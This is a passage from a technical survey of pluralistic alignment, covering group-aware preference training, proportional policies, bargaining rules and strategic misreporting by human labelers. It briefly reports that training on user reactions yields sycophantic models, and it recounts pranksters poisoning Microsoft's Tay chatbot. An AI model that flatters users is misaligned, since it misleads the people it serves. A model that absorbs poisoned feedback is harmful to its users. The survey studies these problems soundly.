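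The usual training seems to make models somewhat worse at steerable pluralism. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could use examples of a person's choices, or of some other pattern, to predict the next one. It compared three models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Accuracy fell significantly in 35 of 76 comparisons and rose in only 7. On ordinary tests of ability, accuracy was more likely to rise than fall. Accuracy may have fallen on the prediction tests because instruction tuning gives models strong default answers that a few examples can't override. Training on data with many valid answers mostly restored the lost accuracy, but seldom raised it above the level before instruction tuning.

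Models also differ in how far prompts can shift the values they express. In *VALUEFLOW* (2026), prompts could push Grok-4 and Gemini-2.5 strongly toward or away from values such as benevolence, while Claude-4 and Phi-4 moved little, especially when asked to reject such values. A low steerability score may therefore reflect a deliberate limit.

The evidence on distributional pluralism is more encouraging, although it comes mainly from surveys. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) describes a method that generates personas and combines their perspectives without training on real opinion data. It reduced the distance from human answer distributions by 8–26% compared with Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that combines models of different communities. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026), a study of book reviews, found that prompting with personas matched the topics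 in human reviews better than making the output more random. But the models covered whole perspectives much less well than individual topics.

*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake et al., 2024) argues that alignment training moves diversity into single answers more than it reduces it. A model without this training gives different short answers on different attempts, while an aligned model gives longer answers that combine several of them. If so, a test that counts how often each short answer appears would make aligned models look narrower than they are.

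*Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports that predicting individuals can also conflict with matching a population. Suppose, for example, that people with identical profiles split 60–40 on a question. A model that always predicts the more common answer is right 60% of the time. A model that gives the two answers in a 60–40 ratio matches the population exactly but is right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

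### One policy for overlapping groups

If groups don't overlap, a developer can give each its own answers by running NLHF separately on each group's preferences. In practice, a user may be young, a parent and a coffee expert, and these groups may want different things. The developer could treat every combination of memberships as a separate group, but 20 yes-or-no attributes have more than a million combinations, most with little or no data.

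In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth solve this problem with Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), which trains one policy whose answers depend on the user's group memberships. The training data consist of one comparison from each person and that person's memberships. The prompt and the list of possible responses are fixed.

The goal is a policy that no fixed policy beats on average within any group. Such a policy always exists, because the developer could in principle give each combination of group memberships its own maximal lottery. No fixed policy would then win on average within any combination, or within any group, since each group is made up of these combinations.

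GLHF approaches the same guarantee without solving each combination separately. Every group has its own policy, called a specialist, and a weight. Training then repeats these steps:

1. A user arrives, and the algorithm mixes the specialists of all the user's groups according to their weights.
2. The user compares a response drawn from this mixture with another chosen at random.
3. For each of the user's groups, the algorithm raises the specialist's weight if the comparison suggests that the specialist is better than the mixture, and lowers it if worse.
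4. Each of these specialists shifts toward the winning response.

The final policy is the average of the mixtures from all rounds, calculated separately for each combination of memberships.

This works for all groups at once for two reasons. First, the mixture has no advantage over itself, so the gains and losses in step 3 cancel out and the total weight barely changes. If a specialist kept beating the mixture, its weight would eventually exceed the total, which is impossible. Second, step 4 is similar to the multiplicative weights update, so no fixed policy can do much better than a group's specialist in the long run. Therefore, no fixed policy can do much better than the mixture within any group.

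The remaining advantage of any rival within group k, measured as its win rate minus its loss rate, is with high probability at most about

εₖ = constant · √[(m − 1) · (1 + ρ + log(K/δ)) / (T · pₖ)].

Here m is the number of responses, K the number of groups, T the number of people who gave comparisons, and pₖ the group's share of the population. The symbol ρ is the largest allowed KL divergence from the reference model, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The formula leaves out a term that grows extremely slowly with T. Adding groups weakens the guarantee only slightly because K appears inside a logarithm. But reaching the same accuracy for a group that makes up 1% of the population takes about 100 times as many people in the data as for the whole population.

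### From win rates to welfare in every group

The inequality behind NLHF's distortion bound applies to one person at a time, so it can be averaged over any group. Let W be a group's average utility under GLHF, and W⋆ its average utility under the best fixed policy for that group. That policy has an advantage of at most ε over GLHF within the group. With L, ℓ and β as before, averaging the inequality gives −ε ≤ 2β(L · W − ℓ · W⋆), and therefore

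W ≥ (ℓ/L) · W⋆ − ε/(2βL).

With enough data and β ≈ 4.6, every group gets at least 43% of the average utility that its best fixed policy would provide. NLHF guarantees the same percentage, but only for the population as a whole.

The result is much better when a group's members share a favorite response and the policy is allowed to give it every time. The group's distortion then approaches 1. In the three-response example, GLHF with the right labels would learn to give A to the majority and C to the minority.

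Labels don't help if they are unrelated to preferences. If the only known attribute is age, and every age group splits 60/40 in favor of A, GLHF answers A to everyone, just as NLHF does. The guarantee still holds for every age group, even though 40% of the people in each don't get the answer they prefer. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth prove that when the labels are uninformative, no method that uses one comparison per person can improve on the worst-case bound.

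Training on the group with the highest loss can neglect a group whose loss is low but could be much lower. GLHF also avoids this problem, because it compares each group with its own best fixed policy. Other methods try to reduce the data needed. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth describe Group Preference Optimization, which learns from several groups and can then predict a new group's preferences from a few examples, but has no welfare guarantee.

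### The coffee study

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth tested GLHF on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They studied six overlapping groups: everyone, and groups defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children, and working from home. The ratings served as utilities, but the algorithms saw only one simulated comparison per person. For a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 personas and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?"

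The table shows the distortion for the worst-off group, averaged over many runs. A value of 1 means the group does as well as it would under its own best fixed policy.

| Method | Coffee | Sky answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF without group labels | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Random choice, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee study, the worst-off group received about 93% of its best achievable utility with GLHF and 78% with NLHF. GLHF without labels did about as badly as NLHF, so most of the gain comes from the labels.

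Random choice also beat NLHF on the coffee question. Training a single policy for everyone raised the population's average but left several groups worse off than with no training. GLHF's advantage over random choice was fairly small here, and a version that compared random pairs did slightly worse than random choice when the simulated people were very inconsistent. Random choice did far worse on the sky question, partly because two of the six answers were factually wrong.

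In the main test, people always chose the coffee they had rated higher, a case in which the welfare bound guarantees nothing. The results were similar with moderately noisy choices (1.09 for GLHF and 1.27 for NLHF). The researchers chose the coffee groups by judgment after seeing some of the data, so the groups a company has on record may be less informative.

Neither test trained a language model. GLHF's guarantee applies to an average of the policies from every round. That average is easy to store when the choice is among four coffees, but impractical for a language model, and self-play has the same problem.

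### Matching population shares without labels

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, consider the case where a developer has no group labels and must give everyone the same policy. They want the policy to give each response about as often as people rank it first. Their method satisfies four axioms:

1. **Monotonicity.** If a response moves up in people's rankings, its probability does not fall.
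2. **Pareto efficiency.** If everyone prefers one response to another, the policy favors it.
3. **Population-proportional alignment.** Each response's probability is at least α times the share of people who rank it first. The factor α may depend on the population but is always above zero, and α = 1 means perfect proportionality.
4. **Population-bounded manipulability.** A limit that depends on a group's size caps the probability it can win for its favorite by misreporting.

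Picking a person at random and giving that person's favorite response satisfies all four. But pairwise comparisons don't show how many people favor each response. In the earlier population, where half of people rank A over B over C and half rank them in reverse, every comparison splits evenly and the favorites are A and C. Other populations with the same even splits have A and B, or B and C, as the favorites. Any policy gives at least one of the three responses a probability of 1/3 or less, even though half of people may favor it. So no method that uses only pairwise win rates can guarantee an α above 2/3 with three responses, or above 2/M with M responses.

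Comparisons do put an upper limit on each response's support. Everyone who ranks a response first votes for it in every comparison, so the share of such people can't exceed its lowest win rate. Kim and colleagues call this lowest win rate u, and make each response's probability proportional to it:

π(y) = u(y) / (sum of u over all responses).

In the three-response example with consistent answers, A's lowest win rate is 0.6, and B's and C's are both 0.4. These add up to 1.4, so the policy answers A about 43% of the time and B and C about 29% each. The factor α is 1/1.4 ≈ 0.71 for both groups. B gets a substantial share even though nobody ranks it first, because the comparisons are also consistent with some people ranking it first.

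This policy gives the majority 0.586 and the minority 0.443. Both groups would do better if the model answered A 15% of the time and B otherwise. So Kim and colleagues' Pareto efficiency axiom, which concerns rankings of single responses, is weaker than Pareto efficiency in utilities.

Proportionality also conflicts with majority rule. A majority rule must always answer A, because A beats both alternatives, but any proportional rule must sometimes answer C. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting b, which the developer can adjust to choose a point between the two rules, and make each answer's probability proportional to u · exp(b · u). In the example, b = 10 raises A's probability to about 85%, and it approaches 100% as b grows.

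They tested the method with b = 0 on rankings of 20 movies by 1,297 people and on a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B. The language model answered questions about favorite colors, and general questions for which simulated users wanted different levels of expertise or different styles. Each table cell shows the win rate, then α. Win rates are against random choice for movies and against the untrained model for the other tasks.

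| Task | Proportional method | Standard method |
|---|---|---|
| Movies | 59.9%, 0.49 | 77.8%, 0.00 (RLHF) |
| Colors | 61.6%, 0.09 | 85.7%, 0.00 (DPO) |
| Expertise | 76.1%, 0.14 | 77.0%, 0.13 (DPO) |
| Style | 84.0%, 0.50 | 84.8%, 0.38 (DPO) |

NLHF did about as well as RLHF on movies (77.1%) and also had an α of zero. Proportionality lowered the win rate by 18 and 24 points on the first two tasks. On the other two, both the drop in win rate and the benefit were small. GPT-4.1 supplied the preferences for those tasks and sorted the model's answers into groups, which made the measurements noisy. An α of 0.09 on the color questions is far from proportional, since the least-served group's favorite appears less than a tenth as often as the group's size warrants.

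Even a perfectly proportional model doesn't match its answers to individual users. A minority member who asks once would have a 40% chance of getting C, no matter what they reveal about their preferences in the conversation.

### When the conflict remains

Giving people different answers can remove the conflict when each answer affects only the person who receives it, as when two people disagree about tone or level of detail. It can't resolve a disagreement between two residents about whether their city should close a street to cars, because the street is either open or closed for both. A model can explain each side's view to its supporters, but if it advises the mayor, it must recommend one plan. Wu and Bodhwani also accept that combining preferences into a single choice can be useful when a system must eventually act. Such decisions still require the bargaining and welfare rules.

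Conflict also remains if people care about what others are told. Suppose each group in the three-response example loses x when the other group receives its favorite, perhaps because it considers that answer harmful. Giving each group its favorite is worth 1 − x to each group, while giving everyone B is worth 0.55. If x is above 0.45, both groups prefer that everyone receive B. Personalization is therefore easier to defend for writing style than for claims about vaccines, where one person's beliefs can affect another's health.

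Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that personalized systems help form the preferences they serve, so a developer can't treat those preferences as a fixed target. People have immediate wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and abstract values, which can conflict and change with experience. A system that learns mostly from immediate reactions may strengthen the wants and weaken the values. Kanwal and Tran propose judging a system by how it changes what people want, including whether they would endorse the change on reflection. Most of their evidence comes from research on human decisions and older media, so the size of the effect for chatbots is uncertain. But a model that gives two groups different answers for years could plausibly move their preferences further apart, and none of the welfare calculations above would count this as a harm.

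### Negotiated norms and a fixed floor

Some critics think that matching preferences is the wrong goal. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) summarizes a proposal by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) to have all the relevant stakeholders negotiate standards for how AI systems should behave instead. This approach is called contractualist because it bases the standards on agreement. It resembles bargaining, but the parties negotiate over general norms instead of payoffs. Two groups that will never agree on whether to choose A or C might still agree that a model should state the facts first and label opinions as opinions. Such a process still has to settle who takes part and what happens if they don't agree.

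Kazeev and Phan also reject preference matching, but they doubt that negotiation is enough, because parties with harmful values could get those values approved. They propose a floor that no group's preferences can override. The model's objective is competence, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem, but it must also be factually accurate, be honest and respect the rule of law. Above this floor, a model can adapt its language and conventions to its users and take different sides of legitimate value tradeoffs.

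Their main argument is that people's reactions often conflict with what they say they want. Users say they want accurate and honest answers but tend to reward agreement, so training on their reactions produces sycophantic models. Accuracy therefore needs an outside check, such as a forecasting score. In the three-response example, if A relied on a false claim that the majority liked, the floor would exclude A no matter how many people wanted it, leaving B as the majority's best remaining response.

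The constraints are sometimes less firm than this suggests. Kazeev and Phan accept that a model will write persuasive sales pitches, because users would abandon an assistant that refused to, but they don't accept fake testimonials. They also accept that companies must follow laws that require a model to leave out information, and they treat unjust laws as a separate problem. Someone still has to judge where persuasion becomes deception and which laws companies should obey, and groups will disagree about both.

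Pluralists can reply that they already accept limits. Sorensen and colleagues allow developers to exclude unsafe answers from the Overton window and to refuse to steer a model toward hateful perspectives. They suggest a similar filter for distributional pluralism, since a common opinion can be harmful. Kazeev and Phan grant that leading pluralists see the need for constraints, but object that the field treats those constraints as secondary. The disagreement is mostly about where to set the limits and who should set them. Such limits also leave many conflicts unresolved, including the one about the street, where both sides can be honest, well informed and law-abiding.

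Current models don't apply such limits consistently. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) tested whether prompts that favored government power or individual rights changed how far models endorsed restrictions on rights. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted this steering in English, but its answers varied much more in the other languages tested, so such limits would protect some groups better than others.

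### Public input at AI companies

AI companies have also asked the public how models should behave. In *Collective Alignment* (August 2025), OpenAI reported surveying more than 1,000 people worldwide and comparing their views with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Participants mostly agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI changed parts of it in response to disagreements. An earlier project, Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, trained a model on rules drawn from public input. Poole-Dayan and colleagues point out that nobody had directly tested whether this training made the model represent more viewpoints.

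When Meta announced Llama 4 in 2025, it said it wanted the model to "understand and articulate both sides of a contentious issue" (quoted by Poole-Dayan and colleagues). This is close to Overton pluralism, but many issues have more than two sides. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found six distinct viewpoints on gun control. In their study, the older Llama 3.3 was among the models that covered the most viewpoints, but Llama 4 was not.

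Surveys like OpenAI's help a company write one set of rules for all users, so the company still has to combine the participants' preferences. If 60% of participants want one rule and 40% want another, it must choose between them or write a rule that lets users decide for themselves.

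## When groups misreport their preferences

The rules so far treat people's answers as accurate, but a group that knows how the developer will use its answers may gain by distorting them. In the three-response example, suppose the developer uses the Nash bargaining rule with 60/40 weights, and the fallback is giving no answer. If both groups report honestly, the policy answers A one time in nine and B otherwise. This gives the majority 0.6 and the minority 0.489.

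Now suppose the majority reports that B is worth 0.5 to it instead of 0.55. If p is the probability of answering A, the rule solves

0.6 · 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5p) = 0.4 / (1 − p), so p = 1/5.

The majority's true payoff rises to 0.2 + 0.8 · 0.55 = 0.64, and the minority's falls to 0.44. The lie works because the rule keeps the majority's *reported* payoff at 0.6, so when the majority reports a lower value for B, the rule gives it more of A.

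The majority does best by reporting a value for B just above 0.45, which gives it 0.673 and the minority 0.4. Below 0.45, B looks worse than a mix of A and C, so the rule switches to 60% A and 40% C, and the majority gets 0.6 again.

A developer would struggle to notice the lie. If people answer with Bradley–Terry noise at β ≈ 4.6, reporting a utility of 0.5 for B instead of 0.55 means choosing A over B 91% of the time instead of 89%, and B over C 91% of the time instead of 93%.

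The minority can gain by claiming that A is worse for it than no answer. If it reports A as worth −0.125, the policy always answers B, and the minority's payoff rises from 0.489 to 0.55. It gains nothing by understating how much it values B.

Groups can also gain by lying under ordinary reward training, because it ranks responses by their average win rates. If both groups answer honestly and consistently, A gets 60%, B 50% and C 40%, so the model answers A. If the minority pretends to prefer B to C, B rises to 70% and the model answers B, which gives the minority 0.55 instead of 0. This lie lowers average utility from 0.6 to 0.55, but it would raise average utility if B were worth 0.7 to both groups. The majority can retaliate by pretending to prefer C to B, which makes the model answer A again.

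An and Du suggest using rules that pick the response that beats all others head to head, whenever one exists, because these rules are harder to manipulate. NLHF without a penalty is one such rule. Here 60% of people prefer A to each alternative, so the rule picks A no matter what the minority reports.

### What Gibbard's theorem rules out

A method is strategyproof if no participant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. In 1978 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that if people may have any preferences over the outcomes, a strategyproof method must be a lottery over two kinds of simple rules. These are rules that let a single person choose from a fixed menu and rules that allow only two outcomes. NLHF, the Borda count and the Nash rule don't have this form, so under each one, someone in some population can gain by misreporting.

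The most appealing method that survives is random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and gives that person's favorite response. Nobody gains by lying, because a false report matters only when its author is picked, and then it can only replace the favorite with something worse. In the three-response example, the policy answers A 60% of the time and C 40% of the time:

| Rule | Majority | Minority |
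|---|---|---|
| Nash, 60/40 weights, honest reports | 0.6 | 0.489 |
| Nash, majority reports B as 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Nash, majority's best lie about B | 0.673 | 0.4 |
| Random dictatorship | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The minority gets 0.089 less under random dictatorship than under honest bargaining, and the majority gains nothing. Even when the majority tells the lie about B that benefits it most, both groups do at least as well under the Nash rule as under random dictatorship.

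The minority's 0.4 is the least it can get if it reports honestly. The size-weighted Nash policy is in the core, so an honest group gets at least its population share of its best possible payoff whatever the other groups report, as long as the developer doesn't let them value a response below a refusal. A developer may therefore reasonably prefer a rule like this to one that groups can't manipulate.

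### The worst case for strategyproof training

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies misreporting in preference training. In its model, k labelers each compare n pairs of responses. Labeler i's reward is a weighted sum of known features, with private weights θᵢ. Labelers care only about the final policy and can answer as if they had different weights. The developer wants the policy with the highest average reward.

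They show that labelers can manipulate two existing methods, the pessimistic welfare method of Zhong and colleagues and MaxMin-RLHF. Suppose one labeler cares only about detail and another only about humor. Response *a* has half a unit of each, while *b* has three quarters of a unit of detail and no humor. With honest reports, *a* wins by a total of 1 to 0.75. If the first labeler pretends to dislike humor as much as they like detail, the reported total for *a* drops to 0.5 and *b* wins, which gives that labeler 0.75 instead of 0.5.

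One liar among many can do far more damage. In another example, every other labeler wants *a*, while the liar benefits slightly from *b*, which also has a lot of some feature that nobody cares about. By pretending to care strongly about that feature, the liar makes the welfare method choose *b*, which is nearly worthless to everyone.

However, any strategyproof method can deliver as little as 1/k of the best achievable welfare. The proof turns elections into training problems:

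1. Treat each candidate as a response with its own feature. Each labeler values their favorite at 1, their second choice at just under 1, and everything else at almost 0.
2. A strategyproof training method then acts as a strategyproof voting rule, so Gibbard's theorem applies.
3. Suppose the k labelers have k different favorites but share a second choice. Following any one labeler produces a total of about 1, while the shared second choice would produce almost k.
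4. Rules with two possible outcomes don't help. If there are many candidates for the shared second choice, such rules almost never pick some of them.

The three-response example has the same structure, since B is everyone's second choice. If B were worth 0.99 to both groups, random dictatorship would still give an average of only 0.52.

When no response has negative value, random dictatorship also guarantees each labeler, in expectation, at least 1/k of the most they could get from any policy, because each has a 1/k chance of being picked.

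### Voting on one feature or question at a time

Gibbard's theorem leaves room for better methods when preferences or policies have a special structure. Kleine Buening and colleagues use this in a method called Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates):

1. Estimate each labeler's weights from that person's comparisons, along with a range of plausible errors.
2. For each feature, take the median of the labelers' weights instead of the average.
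3. Choose the policy that does best under the least favorable plausible medians.

Suppose a labeler likes humor but the median weight on humor is negative. Claiming to like humor even more doesn't change the median, because this labeler's weight is already above it, and claiming to dislike humor can only lower the median. Either claim would change an average.

The argument holds only if the policy can set each feature independently, so that adding humor never reduces detail. The best policy then pushes each feature to its maximum or minimum, depending on the sign of the median, so labelers in effect decide each feature by majority vote. The three-response example doesn't meet the independence condition if each response is its own feature, because making A more likely makes B or C less likely.

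With exact knowledge of the reported weights, the method would be fully strategyproof. Estimation errors leave a small incentive to lie. With high probability, labeler i can gain at most about

constant · κᵢ · √(d/n),

where d is the number of features and κᵢ measures how poorly labeler i's comparisons cover the features of all possible policies. Ordinary performance guarantees require coverage only of the best policy, but a lie could lead to any policy.

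If the k labelers are honest and each makes n comparisons, the loss in average reward is at most about a constant times √(d/k) plus a constant times k · √(d/n). The second term also depends on coverage. Adding labelers reduces the first term but increases the second. If the number of labelers doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term from growing.

The loss vanishes with enough labelers and data only if the median weight also approaches the average weight. That condition fails when a minority feels strongly. In the earlier example with detail and humor, the average weight on humor is +0.34, but the median stays at −0.1 however many people take part. The method would therefore minimize humor, just as the pooled reward model did.

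In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) set aside the estimation problem and ask which rules are strategyproof when people report their weights. They also assume linear preferences, and treat each query as a choice between two responses. A rule is strategyproof exactly when it gives each person their favorite item from a menu that depends only on the other people's reports.

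The Nash rule fails this test. By varying the value it reports for B, the majority can make the policy answer A anywhere from 0% to almost 27% of the time, and B the rest of the time. The majority would choose the top of that range, but if it reported honestly, the policy would answer A 11% of the time.

Voting by issues is one family of rules that passes. For each query, the outcome depends only on which response each person prefers, and more votes for a response never make it less likely. A false vote can therefore only raise the chance of the voter's less preferred response to that query, and it doesn't affect other queries. Majority rule on each query is an example. Random dictatorship has the same average effect on each person as a rule that gives each response with a probability equal to its share of the votes.

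Random dictatorship is therefore one of many strategyproof rules in this setting. In richer settings, such as when people may have any preferences over the outcomes, it is the only strategyproof rule that also respects unanimous preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that the developer doesn't have to draw a dictator for each answer, because a single model with fixed parameters can reproduce random dictatorship's average effect on every person, exactly or as closely as desired.

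They find no limit on how much welfare random dictatorship can lose. This doesn't contradict the 1/k guarantee, because they measure welfare relative to a coin flip between the two responses, so payoffs can be negative. If 99 people prefer one response by 0.01 each and one person prefers the other by 1, the second response gives more total welfare, but random dictatorship chooses the first 99% of the time.

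Real preferences were less extreme. In data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses, random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the best achievable welfare, though some people were still worse off than with a coin flip.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that RLHF on pooled data approaches a strategyproof rule when people answer consistently and the training queries match those in use. This is compatible with the Borda example because their model chooses between responses with the fitted Bradley–Terry probabilities. Standard RLHF instead maximizes the reward, so a lie that changes which response scores highest can change every answer.

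### Learning from work people do for themselves

Lying is tempting partly because it carries no penalty. Two papers from 2020 study situations in which people bear the consequences of their own reports. Both build on assistance games, in which a robot helps a person and has to learn their goals from their behavior. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to several people with different goals. Each person demonstrates how they would do a task, and the robot then tries to maximize the sum of everyone's payoffs. The demonstrations work like votes, so Gibbard's theorem applies if people care mostly about what the robot does afterward.

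Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in a follow-up to *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, show that a useful lie is easy to calculate when the robot uses one of a common family of learning algorithms. These algorithms make the robot's behavior match the average of the demonstrations. If another person demonstrates 0.4 units of some feature and you want the average to be 0.7, you can demonstrate 1.0. In a small simulated grid from the earlier paper, lying helped when the other person had very different goals but not when their goals were similar.

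The follow-up's solution is to learn from work that matters to the person doing it, an arrangement it calls *collegial*. Each person then maximizes

λ · (payoff from own work) + (payoff from the robot's later behavior).

In a single choice with payoffs between 0 and M, a person whose favorite option is worth γ more to them than the next best loses at least λγ by giving a false demonstration. They can gain at most M from its effect on the robot's choice. So if λ is greater than M/γ for everyone, honesty is the best strategy under every learning rule, including those that Gibbard's theorem shows would otherwise be open to manipulation.

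In the three-response example, M is 1 and γ is 0.45, so people's own work must matter more than 2.2 times as much as the model's later behavior. If B were worth 0.99, the factor would be 100. The condition is therefore hardest to meet when a good compromise exists.

A smaller weight λ can still reduce the incentive to lie. With three voters, three options and random tie-breaking, voters have a reason to consider lying for a third of possible preferences when λ is 0, and for a ninth when λ is 1. But in the follow-up's grid simulation, honesty became the best strategy only when λ was above about 100.

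Fickinger and colleagues apply the idea to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. In less than 24 hours, pranksters had taught it to make racist comments. They argue that if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, users would have had more to lose by feeding it offensive text. Preference labeling has no such safeguard, because annotators don't bear the consequences of the response they pick.

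Demonstrations also reveal only people's favorites. The majority would demonstrate A and the minority C, so the robot would never learn that B is a good compromise. In the follow-up, the robot carries out each action only the first time a person asks for it, so people go on to ask for their next choices. In a simplified model, the worst-case ratio of the best possible total payoff to the total achieved then grows roughly with the square root of the number of actions.

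### Charging groups for their influence

Another way to discourage lying is to charge for it. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers groups, such as hospitals or company departments, that share one model and the cost of training it. Each group reports its size and a reward model. The provider then maximizes the size-weighted sum of the groups' payoffs, minus a penalty for departing from the starting model.

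Without payments, lying nearly always helps a group. If it values some responses more than others, and places at least some value on all of them, it can gain by understating how much it values its least favorite. It can also overstate its size.

Sun and colleagues adapt the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism from auction theory, which charges each group for the loss it causes the others:

payment = (others' total if the group were absent) − (others' total with the group present).

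Both totals include the training penalty. In the three-response example with no penalty, the utilitarian rule picks A. If the minority falsely claims that B is worth 0.7 to it, the choice changes to B. The minority gains 0.4 · 0.55 = 0.22 but pays the majority's loss of 0.6 − 0.33 = 0.27, so lying leaves it 0.05 worse off. If B really were worth 0.7 to both groups, the minority would get B by reporting honestly, and would pay 0.18 for a benefit of 0.28.

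If errors in the reward models are at most ε, a group of size w can gain no more than 2wε by misreporting its preferences. Sun and colleagues tested the mechanism with Llama-2 7B on two conflicts, harmlessness against humor and summary quality against faithfulness. Groups got a model that suited them better by inflating their size or exaggerating their differences from the other group, but after payments, honest reporting was best for them in every case. The groups were simulated and had only two simple ways to lie.

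The mechanism needs an extra training run for each group, to find out what would happen without that group. The provider can instead use checkpoints from the main run, which weakens the guarantee of honest reporting, or stop the extra runs early, which can lead to negative payments. The payment formula also requires an objective that adds up the groups' payoffs, so it doesn't work for the Nash or egalitarian rules.

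Using payments also means treating money as a measure of how much people care, which favors wealthy groups. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical for many applications. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points to an older alternative, peer prediction, which pays people according to how their answers relate to other people's. This can reward honest opinions when nobody can check them, but the payment would have to exceed what a person could gain by steering the model.

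### How common strategic labeling is

People change their behavior when they know an algorithm is learning from it. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Each experiment had roughly 200–300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Participants who knew their choices would train an AI changed those choices to teach it to make fair offers, even when they would not benefit. They kept making these changed choices in a later session that didn't train an AI.

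This behavior doesn't look much like the calculated lying in the theory. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) describes three further experiments in which participants could have earned more by training an AI to accept unfair offers. They tended to reject such offers anyway, which suggests that they were following a sense of fairness.

Evidence from recommendation systems comes closer to showing deliberate strategy. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) describes an experiment with a music recommender in which people behaved differently depending on what they believed about the algorithm and whether they expected personal recommendations. Many admitted to "gaming" such systems, though a sizeable share said they did not want to. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) cites reports that TikTok users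 changed how they scrolled, and Uber drivers changed which rides they accepted, in response to the companies' algorithms.

This doesn't show that paid annotators lie to steer language models. A single annotator among thousands has little influence on pooled data and may not know how the developer will use it. Organized groups have more reason to lie, especially when the developer labels answers by group and gives each group a guaranteed weight. These measures protect minorities from being outvoted, but they also make it easier for a group to predict what a coordinated lie could achieve.

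Careless or unstable answers may be a bigger problem than strategic ones. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's recorded preferences and found that 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. People who don't notice such a swap are unlikely to be following a careful strategy when they answer.

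Wu's results also suggest that a successful manipulation could be hard to detect. In tests on reward models, corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels halved the strength of the reward signal, but the standard accuracy measure barely changed.

Even if every annotator is honest, whoever assigns the questions can influence the result. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026), in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, simulated this with existing safety ratings of chatbot responses. They used people's past ratings to predict who would call which response unsafe, then assigned people accordingly. Everyone rated three responses, and every response got the same number of ratings and the same gender mix. In one test, the trained model flagged 72% of new responses as unsafe, compared with 16% when past ratings weren't used to assign people. In another, the figures were 5% and 0%.

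Strategyproof rules don't protect against this, because nobody misreports anything. In a similar test with hazard ratings of road videos, using a public rule to fix some assignments in advance narrowed the gap between models steered in opposite directions.

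## How hard these equilibria and rules are to compute

A formulation helps a developer only if someone can compute its solution, at least approximately. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if an algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. By this standard, the symmetric two-player zero-sum game is tractable, but a game between two groups with separate payoffs probably isn't. Most welfare rules are tractable because a single developer makes the decision.

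### Why the symmetric game is easy

For one prompt and a finite list of responses, the NLHF policy without a penalty is the solution of a linear program, an optimization problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear:

maximize t, subject to Σ π(y) · P(y ≻ y′) ≥ t for every response y′.

The sum runs over y, the probabilities π(y) add up to 1, and t is the win rate that the policy guarantees. *A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games* (2023) gives the equivalent program for any two-player zero-sum game and a second program that finds the opponent's strategy. Polynomial-time algorithms solve both. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) explains that any mixture of two equilibria of such a game is also an equilibrium.

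To see why this approach fails in general-sum games, let two players use policies p and q, with payoffs R₁(p, q) and R₂(p, q). Add up what each could gain by switching alone:

gap(p, q) = max R₁(p′, q) + max R₂(p, q′) − [R₁(p, q) + R₂(p, q)],

where the first maximum is over p′ and the second over q′. The gap is zero exactly at an equilibrium. Each maximum is a convex function, shaped like a bowl. In a constant-sum game the bracket is a constant, so the whole gap is a bowl and a linear program can find the bottom. In a general-sum game the bracket contains products of the two players' probabilities, which can create many separate low points.

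Self-play also works in the symmetric game, through no-regret learning. A player's regret is how much more the best single response would have earned over all rounds. The policy wins half the time against itself, so over T rounds any fixed response wins at most T/2 plus the regret. Its win rate against the average policy is therefore at most 1/2 + regret/T. With m responses and a suitable step size, the multiplicative weights update has regret of at most √(T · ln m / 2), so getting within ε of the 50% guarantee takes about ln m / (2ε²) rounds.

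This number of rounds is manageable even for a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and answers of 500 tokens, ln m is about 5,400, and about 1.1 million rounds bring the average policy within five percentage points. But each round must update the probabilities of more than 10^2,300 possible responses. The linear program is also too large. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) points out that the polynomial-time result is useful only if the program is small enough to write down.

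### Following a path through a huge graph

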